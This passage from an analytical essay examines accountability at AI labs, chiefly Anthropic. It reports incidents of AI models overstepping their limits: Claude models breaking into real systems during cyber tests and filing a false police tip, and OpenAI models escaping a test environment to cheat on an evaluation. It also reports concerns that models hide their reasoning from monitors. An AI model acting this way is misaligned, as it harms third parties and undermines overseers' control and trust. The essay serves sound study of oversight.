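- The trust elects three directors.
- Shareholders elect three, and the seven founders control just over half of those votes.
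- The trust nominates the last director, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of a board committee that the founders are likely to control.

If Anthropic's trustees concluded that Dario Amodei was ignoring a serious danger, they could not dismiss him themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to work through the board, where their three directors would need a fourth vote. That vote would have to come from a director the founders had elected or from the one the committee had approved, and Anthropic has put Amodei's sister, Daniela, on that committee. The founders vote their shares as a block, decided by majority, so four of them could decide who fills the three seats that shareholders control.

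Anthropic defends this arrangement as a way to protect its mission from the market. The founders can outvote shareholders who object to a costly safety measure. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) adds that even if someone hostile to the mission gained the trust's share, the directors would still have to follow the company's rules on public benefit.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the trust can hold Anthropic to account over AI safety only up to a point. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University expects the real test to come when serving the public becomes expensive. If OpenAI had used Anthropic's rules in 2023, Microsoft would have had less influence. The employees could still have threatened to leave, and the directors who wanted to remove the chief executive would have found it harder to get a majority.

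### A promise withdrawn

In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, an early frontier safety framework. It promised to pause if its models' abilities outpaced its safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 the third version of the policy dropped the unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. TBPN Digest (2026) reported that the company cited competitive pressure and the lack of federal regulation.

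Anthropic argues that if it alone stopped, less careful developers would carry on, it would lose its influence over them, and the world might be no safer. Amodei calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a company at the frontier shows that careful development is possible and so raises the standard for the industry. Under new commitments, Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months. It shows the passages it removes from the public version to an internal stress-testing team, technical staff more broadly and some outside reviewers, whom it asks whether the redactions are appropriate.

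Critics reply that a promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company. Longino's argument about public standards applies here, because the old policy gave employees and outsiders a sentence they could quote against Anthropic. It is much harder to show that the company has broken a commitment that depends on what its rivals are doing. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included the change in a list of nine complaints in autumn 2026. He also objected to Anthropic's huge spending on computing power, to a draft federal bill that would have overridden some state safety laws, and to a separate compliance policy with no binding provisions on the company's internal use of models.

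Amodei answered at length, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the exchange in his newsletter, thezvi. Amodei defended the revised policy as necessary for flexibility and called the spending ordinary business. He accepted that the company could have handled three of the nine matters better, including the draft bill. He then listed decisions that he said had put the company at a disadvantage. Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of California's safety law, SB 53, than legislators passed. It had accepted biological safeguards so strict that biologists joked about them. It had held back its Mythos models from general release from February to June 2026 while selected partners used them to strengthen their cyber defences, which he thought had lost it much of a lead of several months.

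Mowshowitz praised Amodei for his detailed reply and agreed that many of these decisions were expensive, though he suspected that other considerations had forced some of them. Neither list is a fair sample of the company's conduct, because Calvin chose decisions that worried him and Amodei chose decisions he was proud of. But the exchange did provide some accountability, since a critic with no power over Anthropic asked specific questions and its chief executive conceded specific errors.

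The withdrawn promise is the hardest of these events to explain, because a company that cared only about profit would have dropped it, and so would one that sincerely thought a careful leader safer than a careless one. Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos suggests that it doesn't always choose the profitable course. But people more or less accept the argument for staying at the frontier when they join the company, so their agreement is poor evidence that the argument is sound.

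### Incidents that Anthropic found late

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models believed they were in a simulation with no internet access, because their instructions told them so. A faulty set-up had connected them to the open internet, and they attacked real targets. The company later found more trouble:

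| Incident | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When Anthropic published it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three break-ins during cybersecurity tests | April at the earliest | Review began on 23 July | 30 July |
| A fourth break-in | January | August | 9 September |
| False tip to the Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 9 October |

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did, but missed others in which the model had internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts for an outside examination by METR, which had not yet read them. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. It found no other case as serious.

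Anthropic learned of the police tip separately. It had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder. Claude filled in the tip form and claimed to remember someone matching a suspect's description, though the page didn't describe a suspect. Claude's instructions prohibited logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports Anthropic's provisional view that Claude was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone.

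The website's filter had marked the tip as spam, and no detective saw it. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them. The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and, according to the dates in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia* (2026), nine more to notify the police. Anthropic was therefore unaware of the tip for most of the delay, which suggests poor monitoring more than concealment.

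Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the tip among several unintended actions. Claude had also exploited a flaw in a university's server to finish a calculation, submitted a real government form when the practice copy failed, and used access tokens to reach data that normally cost money. The company attributed most of these actions to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. It judged the practical effects minimal, briefed the White House, notified the agencies involved and cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. An official at the Federal Trade Commission, which protects American consumers, responded that immediate disclosure was "not optional".

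Anthropic's account of the break-ins changed. In a letter to Congress that it later walked back, it said they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", not as evidence of misaligned goals. In its September assessment, it called Claude's actions misaligned, though narrow in scope. Claude had kept to the exercise and hidden nothing. But when researchers altered a transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 still attacked while acknowledging a greater chance of harm.

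Anthropic's letter played down Claude's part in the break-ins. Christopher Summerfield and his colleagues had warned that people who fear rogue AI may see it where it isn't, but that bias would have led the company to exaggerate Claude's part. The wish to reassure legislators explains the letter better. The people who then examined Claude's behaviour publicly gave a less reassuring account, as defenders of a shared mission would hope.

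Shared belief also does little to explain why Anthropic found the incidents late. OpenAI, whose staff are more varied in outlook, had comparable failures. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation, and that OpenAI apologised in September after one of its agents hacked an Australian health data portal. Both companies gave capable systems more access than they could monitor. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that would work whatever its staff believed. It detects a model trying to escape its test environment, blocks the action and alerts a person.

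### Resignations and anonymous alarm

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, resigned in February 2026. He wrote that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", in himself, in the company and in society. The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* treats this as a sign that commercial pressure was leading Anthropic away from its principles, and points to its work with the US military and its acceptance of money from authoritarian states. Sharma's words are consistent with that reading, but he didn't name any decision he opposed. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) reports that he was leaving partly to write poetry.

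Jacob Coxon made a clearer argument against Anthropic when he resigned in September. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) recounts that Coxon thought the company's safety work was genuine but inadequate under the pressure of the race. He complained that researchers who saw the danger carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also said that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

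Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon the next day. He put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, and he stayed at the company.

Few companies would tolerate a senior employee saying this, and it is strong evidence against the idea that shared beliefs prevent people at Anthropic from admitting failure. But the two men already agreed about the danger. They disagreed about whether a careful company should keep building such systems despite it, and Hubinger's post did not change Anthropic's policy of doing so. People who read a post on X also cannot require the company to reply.

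Whether a developer has a shared ideology does not seem to determine when it slows down. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some work after finding that its forthcoming Astra model might pose critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had insisted only days earlier that its own safeguards were strong enough for it to continue. Anthropic may have been right about its models, but its public commitment to safety did not lead it to pause first.

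On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic doubted whether anyone could safely release the companies' strongest unreleased models. It had spoken to more than two dozen people with knowledge of the internal discussions. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises their two main worries. The first is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, can teach it to cheat and get round restrictions. The second is that advanced models increasingly hide their reasoning or offer explanations designed to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some of the sources thought the problems could be solved, others wanted training to stop, and some feared that executives would put profit first.

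An Anthropic spokesperson answered that a model can be dangerous even if nobody outside the company uses it, and that Anthropic might delay releases even if it lost money. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the Axios report did not include a direct response to the fear about profits.

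Axios found alarm among staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic, though its anonymous sources can't show how many people at each company share it. If ideological homogeneity silenced staff, the alarm should have been louder at OpenAI. The sources' anonymity suggests that speaking openly is still risky. Many Anthropic employees are still waiting to sell their shares, so anyone who persuades the public that its models are out of control may also reduce their own wealth and their colleagues'. OpenAI's staff had a similar financial interest during their company's 2023 share sale. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, said that the American people deserved to hear from the employees directly. A congressional hearing would at least let them speak before lawmakers who could demand answers from their employers.

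### Cases chosen for trouble

These organisations attracted attention because something went wrong, so their histories can't show whether like-minded organisations fail more often than others. Suppose one organisation in ten has a public crisis, whatever its members believe. A movement with a hundred organisations would then have about ten crises, and a critic could find shared beliefs in every case. Testing whether those beliefs affect the risk would require counting the organisations that avoided a crisis as well, and comparing the movement's crisis rate with that of similar organisations elsewhere.

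The three cases also share people and money, so they are not three independent tests. An Effective Ventures trustee helped dismiss Altman, the charity's interim head was one of Anthropic's first trustees, and Bankman-Fried was a major investor in Anthropic. A mistake common to all three might come from the beliefs of the whole movement, or from a few dozen people who kept appointing one another.

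Successful criticism often leaves no public record. A grantmaker may have talked a colleague out of a bad grant, or an engineer may have stopped a release, and neither would have had a reason to tell a journalist. Outsiders mostly learn of failures from organisations that investigate themselves or whose staff are willing to talk. Anthropic found the false police tip in its own records and published it. A developer that kept no transcripts, or never searched them, would have had nothing to disclose in October.

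## Do safety-focused labs answer for themselves better than others?

Comparing AI developers with different outlooks might show whether shared beliefs make trouble more likely, which the histories of troubled organisations can't. If shared beliefs about safety weaken accountability, developers built on those beliefs should answer for their conduct less well than the rest. Anthropic is the clearest case of a safety-focused lab, meaning a developer that gives preventing severe AI harm as a main reason for its existence. OpenAI began as one, and DeepMind's founders had similar ideas before Google bought the company. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were already large businesses when they began to build advanced AI.

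### Scores for published promises

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, scored 12 companies on their frontier safety frameworks. They adapted their 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. Each score runs from 0%, for no mention, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment, and "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". Two researchers gave the first scores, two others checked them, and the team published its reasons.

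Three of the criteria are closest to the critics' charge: whether staff can speak up safely, whether the company has designated people to challenge management about risk, and whether it brings in outside auditors. Anthropic scored 90% on the first. It had promised to let staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, to protect them from retaliation, and to send the board complaints about the officer in charge of the policy. It had also promised not to use non-disparagement contracts in ways that would discourage public warnings about safety.

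Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The Emirati company G42 scored 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, and xAI and Nvidia 16% each. Magic, Naver and Cohere came last with 11%, 10% and 8%. A random ordering of the 12 companies would put Anthropic and OpenAI in the top two one time in 66, so their lead is probably not luck.

However, these totals depend very little on whether anyone can criticise the company. The team gave speaking up and internal challenge less than 1% of the total weight each, and outside auditors 2.5%. G42 did best on these three criteria together, scoring 90%, 50% and 90% respectively. Anthropic scored 25% for internal challenge, half as much as OpenAI, G42 and Nvidia, because it asked for feedback at its own discretion and had no standing group to question its leaders.

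### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and its president, Max Tegmark, organises opposition to superintelligence. For the July 2026 edition, its staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, under 37 headings in six areas. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best. The experts decided how to weight the headings, and the institute averaged their grades.

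Anthropic came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta received a D+, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud received a D- each, and xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral received an F each. For governance and accountability alone, Anthropic received a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C- and Meta a D+.

The institute also rated whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, most drawn from international standards. The table shows the five companies that appear in both scorecards. The first four columns of results come from Stelling and colleagues and the last two from the Future of Life Institute.

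| Company | Overall framework score | Speaking up | Internal challenge | Outside auditors | Overall index grade | Whistleblowing policy (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 90% | 25% | 75% | C+ | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 25% | 50% | 50% | C | 5.4 |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | 25% | 10% | D+ | 4.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 0% | 0% | 10% | C | 5.6 |
| xAI | 16% | 75% | 0% | 10% | F | 1.0 |

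Neither scorecard supports the prediction that safety-focused labs should do worse. But the two differ so much on speaking up that at least one must be a poor guide to what happens when an employee objects. Stelling and colleagues gave Google DeepMind no points for speaking up because they read only its framework, and Google keeps its rules on complaints elsewhere. The institute rated the same company's policy almost as highly as Anthropic's after Google described it in a survey. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 75% because its framework mentions whistleblower protection, but xAI has published no whistleblowing policy, and the institute gave it 1.0.

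The whistleblowing ratings also show weaknesses in Anthropic's policy. It received no marks for acknowledging a complaint within a week or reporting back within three months, while OpenAI received full marks for both. Anthropic also scored zero for a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, although Stelling and colleagues had credited it with promising a route to the board for such complaints. It did receive full marks for letting an anonymous employee exchange messages with investigators, which no other company's policy clearly allows, and for protecting people who report a breach of its safety framework.

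Nobody outside the companies knows how well any of these policies work. All nine scored zero for publishing figures on complaints and their outcomes, for checking afterwards that a complainant has not suffered, and for independent certification.

### Policies and track records

The institute's reviewers thought that Meta's and OpenAI's records fell short of their policies. Meta's policy scored 4.7, but the company has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT, and gave sexual discrimination as the reason.

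The institute found no known case of retaliation at Anthropic, but it also found none at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral. The reviewers disagreed about how to interpret this. A company may have no known cases because it treats critics well, because nobody objects, or because nobody outside hears about the retaliation. Anthropic's record fits both the view that shared beliefs silence dissent and the view that a shared mission makes dissent safe.

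The scores also describe the companies at particular dates. Stelling and colleagues assessed Anthropic's policy of May 2025, before the company withdrew its promise to pause. The index reflects that change, but its evidence ends before Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems.

### Who did the assessing

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, so its staff scored their own organisation's work. Three of them had also helped to write the 2025 paper that they took their criteria from. G42's high marks for speaking up and outside audit may be fair, but a second team should check them. The methods sections of both scorecards explain how the assessors reached their scores but not who paid for the work, although the Future of Life Institute says that its seven reviewers were volunteers.

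The institute itself runs a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation, and one of the 37 headings is support for its own 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. None of the chief executives Tegmark approached signed that call, so this heading can hardly explain Anthropic's lead. The panel also had little reason to favour Anthropic. One member, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, and Encode's Nathan Calvin later published nine complaints about the company.

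But assessors who dislike Anthropic's strategy can still share its view of the dangers, and they will then give high scores to companies that prepare for those dangers. One of the index's six areas is existential safety, meaning readiness for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Mistral, which plays down such risks, failed in that area, and according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, it said that the index doesn't suit its way of developing AI. Without existential safety, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta still have the top letter grades, in the same order. Anthropic also has the highest grade for current harms, which include privacy and the companies' records on serious incidents.

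Cohere's score allows a similar test of the other scorecard. Its framework leaves out the danger of AI systems acting autonomously or copying themselves because it considers the research immature. Cohere received only 10% for its coverage of known risks, a category that makes up a tenth of the total score. Full marks there would have raised its total from 8% to about 17%, just below the median of 18%. Its rejection of the movement's forecast explains part of its low score, but probably not most of it.

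The index's reviewers also questioned premises that are common in the movement. One criticised an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and companies that don't explain how they choose which risks to test for. Another doubted that studying a model's inner workings could be the main way to make it safe, because "detection is not prevention". The panel includes Stuart Russell and David Krueger, who both take the risk of extinction seriously.

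The most troubling result for safety-focused labs is how poorly they scored on finding dangers that nobody has yet thought of. Stelling and colleagues gave both Anthropic and OpenAI 0% for looking for unknown risks before release, though no company scored above 10%. For spotting new risks after release, Meta scored 63%, OpenAI 10% and Anthropic 5%. Meta had described regular workshops with experts to imagine new threats, but was vague about how often they would take place. If shared beliefs improve criticism of methods and weaken criticism of premises, we would expect safety-focused labs to plan in detail for the dangers they foresee and make little provision for surprises, and their frameworks fit that pattern. But Google DeepMind and Amazon also scored only 10% and 5% for new risks after release, so the weakness is not unique to the movement.

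### Other differences between the companies

These companies differ in more than belief. Google and Meta are older and much larger than Anthropic, so they have had more time to accumulate complaints and more staff who could make them. Google's record in the index includes a sales employee's claim that the company punished her for reporting that a manager had made sexual boasts to clients. A tribunal dismissed the claim. Such cases may show something about a company's culture but very little about how it handles dangerous AI. Chinese developers answer to their own government's rules and have less reason to publish voluntary promises, so the institute gave its reviewers a guide to those rules.

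Promises are also easier for some companies to make than for others. Stelling and colleagues point out that a developer far from the frontier can promise strict measures that it may never have to use. A company that markets itself as careful has a commercial reason to publish a careful policy, whatever its staff believe. A founder's fear of AI doesn't seem to be enough to make a company act carefully either. Elon Musk helped start OpenAI and supported California's SB 1047, but his company xAI released its Grok 4 model without the safety report it had promised, and the index's reviewers found no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

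Competition has led companies with very different outlooks to weaken their safety commitments. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause. Shared beliefs about safety can't explain this retreat, since Meta made it too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the labs' voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting alternative.

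The companies did differ in how they explained themselves. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind had replaced firm commitments with vaguer ones without clear justification. For example, Google DeepMind's policy had named three councils that oversaw safety decisions, but the new version mentions only an "appropriate governance function". Anthropic published long arguments for its own change. Giving reasons is part of accountability in Bovens's sense, so Anthropic did better in that respect, though its critics still could not hold it to the old promise.

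### Promises that companies judge for themselves

That lack of power doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six arrangements for governing AI, from sentencing software in American courts to the voluntary commitments of the leading labs. It assesses accountability by whether an independent forum applies Bovens's conditions in practice and has enforced its judgments.

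The US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of AI medical devices received the top rating. Manufacturers must submit evidence before they sell a device, committees question the evidence in public, and the agency can order a recall. Rost classes the labs' commitments as self-governance and considers their design the weakest of the six. Each lab decides what to promise, chooses how to measure its performance and judges whether it has kept its promises.

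Under their safety frameworks, companies of every outlook largely judge themselves. OpenAI's leaders can accept whatever risk remains after safeguards, and Anthropic's 2025 policy left the final decision to its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy. Anthropic promised a yearly outside review of whether it had followed its procedures, but not of whether the results were safe. All 12 companies assessed scored 0% for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish.

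Rost made all the ratings alone and warns that six cases can't show whether oversight is weak because the AI is so capable or because the institutions are badly designed. The medical comparison also makes regulators look slightly better than they should, because most approved devices do one narrow job that an examiner can understand, while some recent models can tell when they are being tested and change their behaviour. But the argument affects how much weight a lab's beliefs should carry. A company's sincerity matters more when it judges itself than when a regulator can order a recall, because without that regulator its staff are almost the only people who can object in time, and nobody outside can correct a blind spot they share.

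### What a better comparison would need

The scorecards rely on the assumption that a lab's founding purpose shows what its staff believe. To test the critics' claim, researchers would have to survey staff at every company anonymously, with identical questions about what they expect from AI and whether they can raise a safety concern without fear. The index already counts 70% agreement on the second question as good practice. Researchers could then check whether companies whose staff have more uniform forecasts are worse at hearing objections, and whether the pattern holds after accounting for company size, age and income.

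They would also need records of what went wrong, including how long the developer took to discover each incident and how long it then took to disclose it. The dates Anthropic published for the false police tip made it possible to tell slow detection from slow disclosure, but no public record allows this for every developer.

A simple count of reported incidents would make labs look worse for searching more thoroughly. Suppose two labs each have ten incidents in a year. If one searches all its records and publishes the eight it finds, while the other checks a small sample and finds one, the first lab will appear eight times worse.

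An outside team could correct for this by searching the same records separately. If the lab finds eight incidents and the outsiders find five, four of which are on both lists, the outsiders have caught half of the lab's eight. They have probably caught about half of all the incidents, which puts the total at about ten. The estimate is sound only if the two teams overlook different things. If there were ten further incidents that neither team would recognise as a problem, the estimate would still be ten when the true number was 20. So the second team would have to include people who don't share the lab's idea of a dangerous incident.

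## Outside evaluators, legal audits and wider participation

METR's work at Anthropic is the closest thing to a second team searching a lab's records. In September 2026 Anthropic asked METR to investigate the four break-ins by Claude models. The Blaze reported that the arrangement would last eight weeks, with the option to continue. Anthropic had found the fourth break-in while preparing transcripts for METR, so the prospect of outside review had some effect before anyone outside the company had read them.

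METR does not appear to have published findings on the break-ins by early December. Its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models pose little danger, are better evidence of what an invited evaluator can achieve.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that dealt with AI automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR thought the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that AI could speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it alone, a possibility missing from Anthropic's argument.

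METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It still agreed that the risk was very low because of other evidence, including its own tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some of the private material its evaluators used: five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The evaluators expected Anthropic to correct the public report and wrote the updated review to cover the changes.

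The next reviewers had narrower access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed part of the August report from the internal text alone. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any of it, but did neither. METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions. The newsletter thezvi summarised the review as questioning Anthropic's methods but affirming that the risk was low. Even unused, the veto weakens the evidence, because readers might never hear of a harsher review that Anthropic had blocked.

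Anthropic gave up that veto for METR's later work. Its *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that the company had begun giving METR employee-level access. Six METR staff received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of how the models are built. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can require only narrowly defined redactions, and METR may dispute them in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking much more control over what reviewers could publish.

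Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. A middle tier of evaluators will be able to publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge.

METR's most important findings came from a study, begun before these terms applied, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. From mid-August to late October, METR reviewed test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and internal surveys, and interviewed about 15 key staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been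 surprised by 1.3 or three times as fast. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI and found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration in the following 12 months.

On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

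In the reviews from May to November, METR criticised the argument but accepted the conclusion that the risk was low. Critics of the movement would expect this from an evaluator that shares the developer's outlook, but an unbiased evaluator would do the same if the risk really was low. The dispute over the threshold is better evidence of independence, because METR was telling Anthropic that the company may have crossed its own threshold without recognising it.

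### Evidence the public cannot see

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose that its conclusions depended on redacted material but could not restore it. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In the statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would harm Anthropic commercially and help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

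His second reason is serious, and a company without commercial motives might make the same decision. But the redactions do particular harm if the evaluator and the company think alike. METR said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Longino's argument about background assumptions applies to this kind of evidence, and nobody with different assumptions has been able to read it.

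The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's admission that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". A second evaluator could reduce that reliance without publishing anything secret. Anthropic could let an economist or engineer who doubts that AI will soon improve itself read the full report under the same confidentiality terms and then publish whether they agree with METR. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* goes further and suggests that Congress subpoena the company.

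METR's finding did not bind Anthropic, which still decides for itself whether a model has crossed its threshold for accelerating AI research. Later in November the company released Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that the model had not. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, argues that Anthropic could not confidently say this days after METR's report. Anthropic has a partial defence, because METR's estimate included a newer internal model and the version of Mythos 5.2's family that METR tested was better at AI research than the one on sale. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. McCandlish had promised a report on where the company stands against its policy, which would at least oblige it to give reasons.

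Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could also have asked for an outside review of the August report. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had this authority and had not used it. Because the trust elects directors, Anthropic's management would have had a stronger reason to respond to a review the trustees commissioned.

### A government tester

By comparison, the UK AI Security Institute is funded by the British government and publishes under its own name. In August it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a cybersecurity exercise in nine of 43 test runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out in October alongside a separate report from the institute. Readers could therefore compare the developer's account with one from a body it doesn't run.

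The institute had contributed to the problem by deliberately giving the model internet access, as it normally did at the time. The model also ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general products. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a single outside partner had also built all four tests involved in the earlier break-ins. Anthropic now requires partners to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models without safeguards.

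Such requirements are sensible, but they give the developer more say over who may test its models. A lab could use them to exclude a careless tester or an unwelcome one, and outsiders would find it hard to tell which. A regulator or a shared industry body could set the same safety rules without having a stake in the results.

### What the law requires

A company can't drop its duties under state law the way Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protects whistleblowers, and gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The Paypers, a payments-industry news site, reports a maximum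 fine of $1 million for a first violation. That is less than a millionth of Anthropic's value at its listing, so the embarrassment of a public case would probably matter more than the money.

If a 72-hour reporting deadline had started when Anthropic discovered the false tip to the Philadelphia police, the company would have had to notify them within three days instead of nine, but it would still have taken 72 days to find the tip. The tip might not have counted as a critical incident, because it was harmless and went to a spam folder. To shorten the 72-day delay, a law would have to require companies to search their own records, and someone would have to check that they did.

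SB 53 may also have weakened some promises, as Nathan Calvin's complaint about Anthropic's separate compliance policy suggests. A developer that faces penalties for breaking its published framework has a reason to promise less in it. Legislators can prevent this only by setting some of the framework's content themselves.

Illinois will require more than publication. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits begin in 2028. If Anthropic continues to improve its models at the pace METR estimated, by then it will have made progress that would have taken more than two years at the older rate.

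The federal arrangement will start sooner and is voluntary. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as signatories of the White House accord of September 2026. The companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December that they had agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. Each company may therefore choose its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did under the old rules, and may do so before part of what the auditor should look for has been settled.

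Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that talk of auditing AI companies puts "the cart before the horse". Accountants can compare a company's books with agreed rules, but AI companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could cleanly verify, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A company can report good scores on tests of its model's behaviour without anyone knowing whether training only taught the model to pass the tests.

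Cotra wants companies to publish more of the evidence itself, so that many researchers can argue about what it means and eventually develop standards. Even before those standards exist, an audit in 2028 could usefully check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, reported the results accurately and searched its records for incidents. But a developer could pass such an audit every year even if its framework overlooked a danger.

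### Channels for dissent inside a lab

Employees usually see a problem long before an auditor does. Anthropic promises to accept anonymous complaints, and SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but the person who receives a complaint may still not act on it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance to propose safeguards for a hypothetical government project to build AGI. One is a complaint channel that must resolve the dispute. A technical employee could file a concern through a surrogate, who would argue the case while the employee stayed anonymous. The project would also have a board with legal power to stop a training run, and a team that estimates risks separately from the people who manage them.

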